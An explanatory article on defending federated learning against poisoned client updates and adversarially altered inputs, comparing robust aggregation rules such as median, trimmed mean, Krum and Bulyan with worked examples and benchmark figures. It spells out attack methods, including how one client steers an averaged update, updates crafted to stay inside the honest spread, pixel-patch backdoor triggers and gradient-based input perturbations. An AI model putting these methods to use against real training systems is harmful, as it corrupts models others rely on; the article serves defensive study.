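# Robustness at inference and robustness in training: defending federated learning against altered inputs and poisoned updates

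## How a federated model can be attacked during training and after it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. A central server runs the training. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016. Google uses the method for Gboard, its phone keyboard, and Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri".

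*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. Cross-device training draws on a million to ten billion phones or other small devices, most of which take part at most once. Cross-silo training involves 2 to 100 organisations, most of which take part in every round.

During training, a client can attack a federated model by sending the server a harmful update. After training, anyone who controls the model's inputs can alter one so that the model produces a wrong output. Engineers usually defend against harmful updates by replacing the server's plain average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of outlying updates. They usually defend against altered inputs with adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. Both kinds of protection are called robustness, but a system can have either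 one without the other.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues break a round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and a cross-device round takes between 50 and 5,000 devices.
2. The server sends the chosen clients the model's current parameters and a training program.
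3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the model's error on that data.
4. The clients return their updates, and the server merges them into one. The formula for merging is the aggregation rule. The server may drop slow clients once enough others have reported.
5. The server adds the merged update to the model.

A cross-device model usually needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds, over one to ten days.

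Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, put the round into symbols. Client $k$ receives the parameters $w_t$ and takes several steps of the form $w \leftarrow w - \gamma_t \nabla \ell_k(w)$, where $\ell_k$ is the loss, a measure of error on that client's data, and $\gamma_t$ is the step size. The client ends at some new parameters $w_t^{(k)}$, and its update is the difference between the two. The server then computes

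$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \mathcal{A}\left(w_t^{(1)} - w_t,\ \dots,\ w_t^{(n)} - w_t\right)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule. When $\mathcal{A}$ is the plain average, the algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, the most common one. The server has no access to $\ell_k$ or to the data behind it, and nothing in the formula depends on whether a client really did the training.

### One bad update

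Suppose a model has one parameter and ten clients. Nine of them find that the parameter should rise and send an update of 1.0, but the tenth sends −100. The average is (9 × 1.0 − 100) / 10 = −9.1, so the tenth client makes the parameter move about nine times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

In computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, through malice or fault. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client has complete control over any weighted sum of updates in which every weight is non-zero. To make the result $U$, the client works out the others' weighted total, subtracts it from $U$, and divides the difference by its own weight. If the server averages ten updates and the nine honest ones are all 1.0, the Byzantine client sends $10U - 9$. Sending −9 leaves the parameter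 unchanged, and sending −19 reverses the honest step. In a model with millions of parameters, the client repeats this calculation for each one. Changing the weights does not help unless the server gives the Byzantine client a weight of zero, which requires the operator to know which client it is.

An attacker must know the other updates to move the average to an exact target, but it can ruin the average just by sending a large update. An update of −100 among values near 1.0 is easy to spot, so a competent attacker would avoid it. Avent and colleagues note that Byzantine clients that can see the model or the honest updates can match the size and spread of the honest ones. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), a malicious client's first attack stood out in every round on accuracy checks and on the statistics of its updates. The researchers then added those checks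 to the client's training objective, and its updates escaped detection in most rounds.

### One altered input

An attack on a finished model can exploit the sum that the model computes from its input. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which decides the class. If every weight is +1 or −1, an attacker can move each pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each pixel then adds 0.01 to the score, which rises by 784 × 0.01 = 7.84 in total. A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

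The attack works because the pixel changes all push the score in the same direction. If the attacker raised or lowered each pixel at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.28. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show that with $n$ inputs, an average weight of size $m$ and a limit of $\epsilon$ on each change, the score can shift by $\epsilon m n$. With the same limit per pixel, the effect grows with the number of pixels, so large inputs are easier to attack.

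An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. Security researchers call an attack with such inputs evasion. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits readable to people, raised the error rate to 99 per cent. For deep networks, which are not linear, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the error grows as each pixel changes, and moved every pixel by the limit in the direction that increased the error. On GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, a limit of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label the network gave a photograph.

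An altered image spreads the change in nearly the opposite way from a poisoned average. To poison the average, the attacker changes one of the ten updates by a large amount and leaves the other nine alone, so a filter can look for the outlier. To alter the image, the attacker changes all 784 pixels slightly, and no pixel stands out enough for such a filter to detect.

### Two objectives

Whoever defends the training run wants a model that serves the honest clients. Chen and colleagues write the goal as

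$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{H}} \ell_k(w), \qquad f < \frac{n}{2}$$

where $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ of them are Byzantine and may upload arbitrary updates, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of the honest remainder. Whoever defends the finished model wants right answers on altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave that goal its standard form, which in matching notation reads:

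$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $w$ again stands for the parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\ell$ for the loss on that input, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the inputs the model may receive, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes the attacker may make. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for each input. In the outer part, the defender looks for parameters that keep the average of those worst losses low.

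| | Attack on training | Attack on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The updates of up to *f* of the *n* clients | The input that reaches the model |
| What limits the attacker | The number of clients; each may send any update | The size of the change; any input may change |
| When the attacker acts | While the parameters are still changing, perhaps in every round | After training has ended |
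| What counts as failure | A model that serves honest clients badly, or that carries planted behaviour | A wrong answer on an input altered within the limit |

The training objective leaves Byzantine clients out of the sum because they may hold no data, or may lie about what they hold, so the server cannot lower their loss. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore treats the average over all clients as impossible to minimise once some of them are Byzantine. The objective also requires $f$ to stay below half. If half the clients are Byzantine, they can behave like a second population with its own consistent data, and the server cannot tell from what it receives which population is honest.

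Even an honest majority does not make the problem fully solvable, because honest clients differ. A hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates, which the server can find hard to distinguish from a clever attacker's. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that robustness is impossible without some bound on how far the clients' data differ. Failure in training is therefore a matter of degree. A common measure, which *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) uses, is $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience. It requires that, with $f$ attackers present, training end at parameters where the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at most $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, small changes to those parameters can barely reduce that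 loss. (This $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance on the gradient and is unrelated to the limit on pixels.) The same paper cites a lower bound on the error that remains under any algorithm, which rises with the share of attackers and with the differences between honest clients.

The loss on the honest clients' data does not measure how the model behaves on inputs absent from that data. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, one malicious client made the global model misclassify chosen inputs with full confidence while training still converged. A defender who checked only whether the honest clients' loss converged would have accepted that model. Measuring planted behaviour therefore requires a separate test on inputs the attacker chooses.

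Failure is easier to define for the trained model, which fails on a given input if any permitted change fools it. Mądry and colleagues stress that a low worst-case loss is a guarantee against every change in $\mathcal{S}$. The guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. They let each pixel move by a small fixed amount, as in the sum above, and say that better notions of visual similarity remain to be found.

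Each formula accounts for only one kind of attacker, because the honest clients' loss omits the input perturbation $\delta$ and the worst-case loss over inputs omits the clients. A model trained without any attacker can still fail on altered inputs, as the linear model did when its error rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Similarly, training the other nine clients on adversarial examples leaves a server that averages updates just as exposed to the client that sends −100.

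### What a defender needs to know about the attacker

"Up to $f$ clients" and "changes within $\mathcal{S}$" have to be specified for each real system. Avent and colleagues propose a list of what to specify for federated learning, grouped under five characteristics of the attacker, which they say is incomplete.

| Characteristic | Possibilities | What the defender asks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Altering client data; altering updates; altering inputs after training | Who can join training, who can touch client data, who can alter inputs? |
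| Model inspection | No sight of the parameters (black box); sight of an old version (stale white box); sight of the current ones (white box) | Who can see the parameters? |
| Collusion | None; between clients of different rounds; among clients of the same round | Can attackers coordinate? |
| Participation rate | A single round, up to every round | How often can one attacker take part? |
| Adaptability | Fixed at the start, or changing as training goes on | Can the attacker react to the defence? |

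The share of clients that are malicious depends heavily on the setting. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10 per cent of the clients. Among millions of phones the malicious share may be tiny, and Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, argue that a method that tolerates only a tiny share would still be an achievement, and a more realistic goal than tolerating a large one. But a small share limits the damage only if the server also limits the size of each update. If 4,999 phones send 1.0 and one sends −100, the average falls only to 0.98. If that one phone sends −100,000, the average is about −19. One person can also register many fake clients, called a Sybil attack, and a server that cannot inspect client data has little evidence for detecting them.

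Participation rates differ just as much. If 5,000 of 100 million phones take part in each of 1,000 rounds, any given phone has about a 5 per cent chance of taking part even once. An attacker with one phone gets one or two chances at most. An attacker with 1 per cent of the phones has about 50 in every round, and a malicious hospital in a consortium of ten takes part in every round. A single round can be enough for some purposes, though. Avent and colleagues cite work in which poisoning one round planted hidden behaviour in a model.

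Colluding attackers can defeat a defence that withstands a single attacker. Blanchard and colleagues describe a rule for choosing among updates that withstands one Byzantine client but fails against two, because one can send an extreme update that shifts the centre of the group while the other sends that centre. Papers on Byzantine clients mostly allow such cooperation, but they differ in how much they let the attackers see. Blanchard and colleagues give them full knowledge of the system, including the honest updates of the current round. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* also lets them observe the other clients' updates. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, attackers learn about honest data only through what the server published in earlier rounds. A defence that holds against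 attackers with full knowledge also holds against those who know less, but the reverse is not guaranteed, so two defences "against Byzantine clients" may offer quite different protection.

Federated learning puts the defender at a disadvantage because it exposes the model's parameters to clients. A company that trains a model in its own data centre can keep the parameters secret and let outsiders see only the model's answers. A federated server has to send the parameters to the clients in the second step of every round, because the clients need them to compute updates. The finished model often runs on the same devices. Avent and colleagues conclude that the black-box case generally does not apply to federated learning and that the need for defences against white-box evasion is greater. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an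 attacker who starts with little knowledge and gains full knowledge over repeated rounds.

A client that took part in only one round has only an old copy of the model if the finished version stays on the server. But Goodfellow and colleagues report that models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial examples, so an example built on the old copy has a fair chance of fooling the current model. It is prudent to assume that the attacker can compute gradients on a model very close to the real one.

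Many people besides the clients can alter inputs. Raj P V and colleagues list the end users of a deployed service among the possible attackers, since they have access to the final model. Someone can also tamper with a road sign without owning a car, let alone one that took part in training. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data affects federated training, is therefore too narrow in naming only clients as the source of evasion.

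All of this assumes an honest server. An attacker who takes over the server can change the model at will, and no aggregation rule can prevent this. Avent and colleagues exclude this case, and Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server.

### Five cases

Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the updates so that the trained model performs worse or misbehaves. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The table sorts five cases by what changes and when, and its last column marks those in which an attacker prepares the model during training and exploits it afterwards.

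| Case | What changes | When | Kind | Crosses from training to inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty client | Its updates, by accident | Training | Byzantine fault without an attacker | No |
| Label flipping | The labels on a client's training data | Training | Data poisoning | No |
| A backdoor | Client data or updates; later, usually, a trigger in the input | Training, then inference | Poisoning with a planted behaviour | Yes |
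| An altered road sign | The input alone | Inference | Adversarial example | No |
| A client that weakens the model | Updates; later, the inputs | Training, then inference | Poisoning that prepares for adversarial examples | Yes |

The table includes the faulty client because the server cannot distinguish an accidental fault from an attack. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and skewed data samples as everyday causes of Byzantine behaviour. Another would be a bug that inverts the pixels of every photograph on one model of phone. The server's operators would not notice this directly because the server never receives the photographs. Avent and colleagues expect such failures to be less damaging than attacks but possibly more common.

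*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tests label flipping and a backdoor in an experiment with ten clients and runs of 50 rounds. The researchers made none, one, three, five or all ten of the clients malicious. Malicious clients tampered only with their own training data and otherwise followed the protocol. For label flipping, each relabelled all its pictures of circles as donuts without changing the images. For the backdoor, each took 20 per cent of its pictures that did not show donuts, turned a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in the bottom-right corner white, and relabelled those pictures as donuts. A model that has learned this trigger classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels any picture containing the pattern as a donut. The clients trained only the final layer of the network, so the backdoor could work only if the earlier layers already responded to the pattern in a way the final layer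 could use. A client that trains the whole network can teach it to detect the pattern, which makes the attack easier. The defender therefore also needs to establish how much of the model clients may change, which the list of five characteristics omits.

Both of those attacks work through data. An attacker who controls the client's software can instead write the update directly, which is at least as powerful because poisoned data does harm only by producing a poisoned update. In practice, it seems to be much more powerful. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, mislabelling was ineffective even when the number of mislabelled examples was about as large as a client's whole dataset, but a single client that crafted its updates succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the poisoned signal. Poisoning data is much easier, however. Wang and colleagues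 observe that it requires only some influence over how a client collects its data, and that noisy collection can have the same effect without an attacker.

Backdoors and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because in both, someone usually gives a doctored input to a finished model. They differ in whether the same input would fool a model whose clients had all been honest. The altered road sign would, because it exploits weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind. The white pattern in the corner generally would not, because a model has to be trained to react to it. Some backdoors don't even need a doctored input. Avent and colleagues describe one that makes a model label all green cars as birds, so once it is planted, the attacker only has to wait for a green car. A model that is robust to tiny changes in every pixel may still misread the altered road sign, because a sticker changes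 a few pixels a great deal and may exceed the limit the model was made robust to.

The client that weakens the model is the hardest case to classify. It tries to make the model more vulnerable to later adversarial examples, but it plants no trigger and may leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. Avent and colleagues sketch two versions of this attack. An attacker can create a weakness to one particular kind of adversarial example, or can undermine adversarial training in general so that it runs but gives little protection. A search for backdoors could miss either one. Neither objective as written covers this case, because the honest clients' loss on unaltered data can stay low while the worst-case loss rises. Avent and colleagues called work on such combined attacks speculative and largely unexplored.

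Research papers still confuse attacks during training with attacks after it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that evasion is "sometimes misclassified as data poisoning", because both involve manipulating data. In the same year, Raj P V and colleagues defined data poisoning as "training or inference data manipulation". Nguyen and colleagues make a similar mistake in their own list of defences against evasion. The list includes FedDef, which they judge largely by how well it hides training labels from someone trying to reconstruct them from updates, and that is a privacy problem. It also includes USD-FL, which compares the clients' models on a small reserve dataset and excludes the outliers from aggregation. This filter acts only on clients, so it cannot stop an altered input from someone who never joined the training.

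## Defending training with robust aggregation

Robust aggregation changes only the formula the server uses to merge updates in each training round. The best-known formulas are the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. They all assume that honest updates are closer to one another than to malicious ones, and most of their failures occur when that assumption is false.

### Four rules and seven updates

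For example, a model might have one parameter and seven clients. Six are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The seventh is Byzantine and sends −100, which lowers the plain average of all seven to −13.3.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values it received for each parameter and keeps the middle one, here 1.0. If fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, the middle value either comes from an honest client or lies between two honest values, so an attacker cannot push any parameter outside the range of the honest clients' values.

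For the trimmed mean, the server drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Chen and colleagues write parameter $j$ of the result as

$$\big[\mathrm{TM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big]_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}_j} x$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the updates and $\mathcal{X}_j$ holds the $n-2f$ values that remain. With $f=1$, the server drops −100 and 1.5, and the other five average 1.02. Unlike the median, this rule needs the operator to choose $f$ in advance.

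Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, treats each update as one point in space and picks the point with the closest neighbours. Update $i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ holds the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it. With seven clients and $f=1$, each update has four such neighbours. Those of 1.0 are 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.3, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.15, the lowest of the seven. The score of −100 is about 40,764. The server uses 1.0 as the merged update and discards the rest. Because the score ignores distant updates, Krum also withstands the collusion between two clients that defeats simpler selection rules.

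Krum requires $n > 2f+2$ so that at least one of an update's $n-f-2$ neighbours is honest even if $f$ of them are Byzantine. Some papers give the looser condition $f < n/2$ because they use a modified Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) reaches that limit by counting one more neighbour.

Krum discards most of the honest clients' updates. Its variant MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, and with $m=6$ it returns exactly 1.1 in the example. Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues published one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), nine years after Krum.

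Krum has another weakness in large models, because a distance over all parameters can hide a big change in one. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 on each. The two updates are then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 apart. An attacker can send the honest average with 7 added to a single parameter, which is 700 times the usual difference, and that update is also about 10 from every honest one.

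El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Sébastien Rouault designed Bulyan in 2018 to close this gap. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the update it picks each time, until it has set aside $n-2f-2$ of them. For each parameter, it then takes the median of these updates and averages the values nearest to that median. In the example, Krum picks 1.0, then 1.1, then 0.9, and the result is 1.0. The 2022 survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* puts the attacker's remaining leeway on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a model with $d$ parameters.

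Bulyan needs many more honest clients in return. Krum must still have $2f+3$ updates to choose from at its last pick, and the median stage needs at least $2f+1$ chosen updates so that most of them are honest. The update picked last counts towards both totals, so the server needs $(2f+3)+(2f+1)-1 = 4f+3$ clients.

| Rule | Condition | Most Byzantine clients among 10 | Among 17 | Result on the seven updates |
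|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None allowed | 0 | 0 | −13.3 |
| Median | *n* > 2*f* | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | *n* > 2*f* | 4 | 8 | 1.02 |
| Krum | *n* > 2*f* + 2 | 3 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Bulyan | *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. The computation for the median grows in proportion to the number of clients, but Krum compares every pair of updates. This is trivial for ten hospitals, but 5,000 phones require about 12.5 million distances per round, each computed over all the model's parameters.

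### How far off the result can be

The conditions in the table say when a rule gives some guarantee, but not how good the guarantee is. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the measure that most later theory uses. A rule $\mathcal{A}$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates and for every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert \mathcal{A}(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

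where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The left side is the squared error of the merged update, if $S$ is the honest group. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance within that group. The inequality has to hold for every possible $S$ because the server does not know which clients are honest.

For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues proved the bound with

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

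In the example with seven clients, $\kappa$ is 1.44 and the honest variance is 0.057, so the guarantee allows a squared error of up to 0.082. The actual error was 0.08, which gives a squared error of 0.0064. There is also a proof that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$.

| Clients | Byzantine | κ for the trimmed mean | Guaranteed error, in honest standard deviations | Lowest κ any rule could have |
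|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.125 |
| 17 | 4 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 4 | 36 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 51 | 24 | 432 | 20.8 | 8 |

With 51 clients, of which 24 are Byzantine, the trimmed mean is still within its stated tolerance. But the server discards 48 of the 51 values for each parameter and averages the remaining three, and the guarantee allows the result to be 21 standard deviations from the honest average. An update that far off may point in the wrong direction. The last column rises too, so switching to a better rule can recover only part of the loss. The claim that a rule "tolerates any minority" should therefore not reassure an operator who expects close to half the clients to be malicious.

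The same $\kappa$ also appears in a guarantee for the finished model. Allouah and colleagues showed that, after $T$ steps of full-gradient training, the squared gradient norm of the honest clients' loss is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. Here $G^2$ bounds how far the honest clients' gradients differ from their average. More training does not reduce the first term. If all honest clients had the same data, $G$ would be zero and that term would vanish for any finite $\kappa$.

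These are worst-case bounds, and some are loose. For 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, the 2023 analysis gives an upper bound of 8.7 on Krum's $\kappa$. The formulas of Bareilles and colleagues put the true value between 1.6 and 8.4, and MultiKrum's between 1.8 and 5.3 when it averages 13 updates. Because the ranges overlap, MultiKrum has not yet been proven better in this setting, although it consistently performs better in experiments.

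Allouah and colleagues also proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, a step to run before any of these rules. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, itself included, then applies Krum or the median. If the rule alone has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. With 1,000 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, this lowers Krum's bound from 6.1 to 0.57. With 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, it raises the bound to 23.8. Mixing still helped a great deal in their experiments with those same numbers, so the bound is a poor guide to which rule will do best in a small consortium.

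### Attacks within the honest spread

"A little is enough" (Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, 2019) introduced the standard way to get past an outlier filter. The attackers estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then all send a value slightly to one side of the average.

In the example, the honest standard deviation is 0.24. Suppose the seventh client sends 0.86, one standard deviation below the honest average, instead of −100. The median stays at 1.0 and the trimmed mean is 1.03. But Krum now picks 0.9 instead of 1.0, because the malicious value makes the lower end of the group denser. Bulyan also returns 0.9. This error is twice as large as the one caused by −100. Attackers can push in the same direction in every round, while the random differences between honest clients tend to cancel over time.

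*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack called Min-Max. The attacker starts from the average of the honest updates and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction, while staying no farther from any honest update than the largest distance between two honest ones. A test based only on distances could not reject such an update without also rejecting some honest client.

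Allouah and colleagues measured how much attacks reduce accuracy on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, and a very different mix of digits on each client. Without an attack, training reached 98 per cent accuracy. They then ran "A little is enough" and four other attacks against each aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy under "A little is enough" | Lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks | Lowest accuracy with mixing added |
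|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 68.7% | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 27.5% | 79.0% |

Guessing among ten digits gives about 10 per cent accuracy, so the model trained with Krum did no better than chance. The figures record the best accuracy at any point in training, so the final accuracy may have been lower. The trimmed mean did worst against sign flipping, a crude attack in which clients reverse their updates. The subtlety of the attacks therefore does not fully explain the damage, much of which came from the uneven data.

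The sign of this attack is accuracy that levels off well below what the same clients reach in a run that the operator trusts. The logged update sizes and distances all look normal.

### Uneven data

Differences between honest clients widen the spread in which an attacker can hide. They also make robust aggregation harmful when there is no attacker. Suppose three of ten hospitals treat a rare disease, and one parameter matters only for recognising it. Those three send 1.0 for that parameter and the other seven send 0. The plain average is 0.3, so the model slowly learns about the disease. The median and the trimmed mean with $f=3$ are both 0, and Krum picks one of the seven updates with 0. Each rule discards the three hospitals' values as it would an attacker's, so the model never learns to recognise the disease.

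Overall accuracy may barely fall in such a case, because few test patients have the disease. The failure shows up in the accuracy for each class and each client, measured without attackers and compared with the results of plain averaging.

Mixing reduces the problem because each mixed update already combines updates from most of the clients. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) also starts from the observation that no single honest update represents the rest when data is uneven. It adds that colluding attackers often send nearly identical updates, which Krum scores as trustworthy. PRODIGY therefore multiplies two scores for each client. The first is higher when the client's update is close to other updates, excluding its closest neighbours. The second is higher when those closest neighbours differ from one another. The server drops the $f$ lowest-scoring clients and averages the rest,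 weighted by score. Attackers could respond by varying their updates somewhat, but they would then push less consistently in one direction.

### A wrong guess of *f*, and bad rounds

Most of these rules need a value for $f$, which is unknown, so the operator has to supply a guess, $\hat f$. If the honest client that sent 0.8 turns malicious and also sends −100, a trimmed mean with $\hat f=1$ removes only one of the two −100s. The result is −19.1, which is worse than the plain average with one attacker. Chen and colleagues proved that guessing too low can make the error arbitrarily large.

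Overestimating the number of attackers lowers accuracy. A rule built for $\hat f$ attackers provably cannot have a $\kappa$ below $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$ when $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers. With 17 clients and 4 attackers, this floor is 0.44 for a correct guess and 1.6 for a guess of 8. With no attackers, a guess of 8 still leaves a floor of 0.89. The median needs no guess, but its $\kappa$ is also 0.89 when every client is honest, so it always loses roughly as much accuracy as the most cautious setting. An operator who is unsure should guess high, because a low guess lets training collapse suddenly once enough attackers join. A high guess still causes a permanent loss of accuracy, which is easy to blame on something else.

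Even a correct count of malicious clients in the whole population can be wrong for a particular round. When the server samples 10 of 100 clients and 10 of the 100 are malicious, it draws one attacker on average, but some rounds contain several, and a few may contain a majority. Attackers can also create such rounds deliberately. In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), malicious clients alternate between honest and poisoned updates, so the attack is concentrated in some rounds and absent from others. A fixed $\hat f$ then discards honest updates when there is no attack and lets poisoned ones through when the attack is concentrated. Logging accuracy every round will show abrupt drops and recoveries that an average over many rounds hides.

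### How the rules do against backdoors

The theory above concerns the honest clients' loss, which a backdoor barely affects. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs 14 attacks and 17 defences under common conditions, provides the most systematic evidence on backdoors. In its main tests, the attacker controls 10 per cent of the clients and the server picks clients at random. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the server picks 10 of 100 clients in each round. A malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 training examples whenever the server selects it.

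The table gives the share of triggered inputs that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The first three columns cover attacks repeated over 300 rounds. A3FL and IBA use triggers that the attacker optimises against the current model, while the fixed pattern stays the same. In the last column, the malicious clients took part in only one round but scaled up their updates.

| Server's rule | Fixed pattern | A3FL | IBA | Fixed pattern, one scaled round |
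|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |

Against the repeated fixed pattern, the median did no better than no defence, and the trimmed mean did worse. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the low poisoning rate, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones. Krum, by contrast, blocked the repeated fixed pattern but failed against the single scaled round, probably because the scaled updates lay close to one another and so received good scores. Testing Krum only on repeated attacks, or the trimmed mean only on the scaled one, would therefore give a defender false confidence.

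No aggregation rule helped much against IBA. Its trigger fooled the model up to 60 per cent of the time even before the attackers had poisoned anything. The attack works partly as an adversarial example, and changing the aggregation rule does not address that part.

Detection methods did little better. FLAME, which clusters the updates and discards outliers, caught 11.5 per cent of the malicious updates carrying the fixed pattern, and only 4 per cent of the updates it flagged were malicious. MultiKrum caught 83 per cent, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. Under IBA it caught 82 per cent, but the backdoor still succeeded every time.

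Several published attacks also turned out to be weaker than first reported. One splits the trigger among colluding clients, and it did worse than an undivided trigger when the clients took part in different rounds. The code released for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became considerably less successful after Dao and colleagues corrected this. A defence that stops the original version of such an attack may only be stopping an effect of the error.

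Yue and colleagues report a similar finding for attacks that lower accuracy, with none of the defences they tested holding against every attack. They propose a server that chooses among several rules during training. They also present a new attack that does 5 to 15 per cent more damage than earlier ones.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Updates can reveal a client's data, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These masks make each update look random, but they cancel in the sum. In the example, the server would learn only that the seven updates sum to −93.4. That would show that something was wrong, but not which client sent the bad update.

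The four robust rules need information that this protocol hides. For the median and the trimmed mean, the server must sort the individual values of every parameter. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, and Bulyan needs both the individual values and the distances. Nearest-neighbour mixing and PRODIGY also start from pairwise distances. Dao and colleagues state that their benchmark assumes a server that can see unencoded updates in full. An operator who turns on secure aggregation in its ordinary form can only use the plain average.

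One compromise is to split the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group and apply a robust rule to the group totals. However, one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's total. With 100 clients in ten groups, five attackers in five different groups can corrupt half the totals. The median is therefore guaranteed to protect against only four malicious clients, compared with 49 if it were applied to individual updates. Clients can also carry out the rule's comparisons under encryption, which preserves the rule but adds computation and communication. Limiting the size of each update is easier to combine with secure aggregation, but malicious clients will ignore the limit, so the protocol has to include a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is within it.

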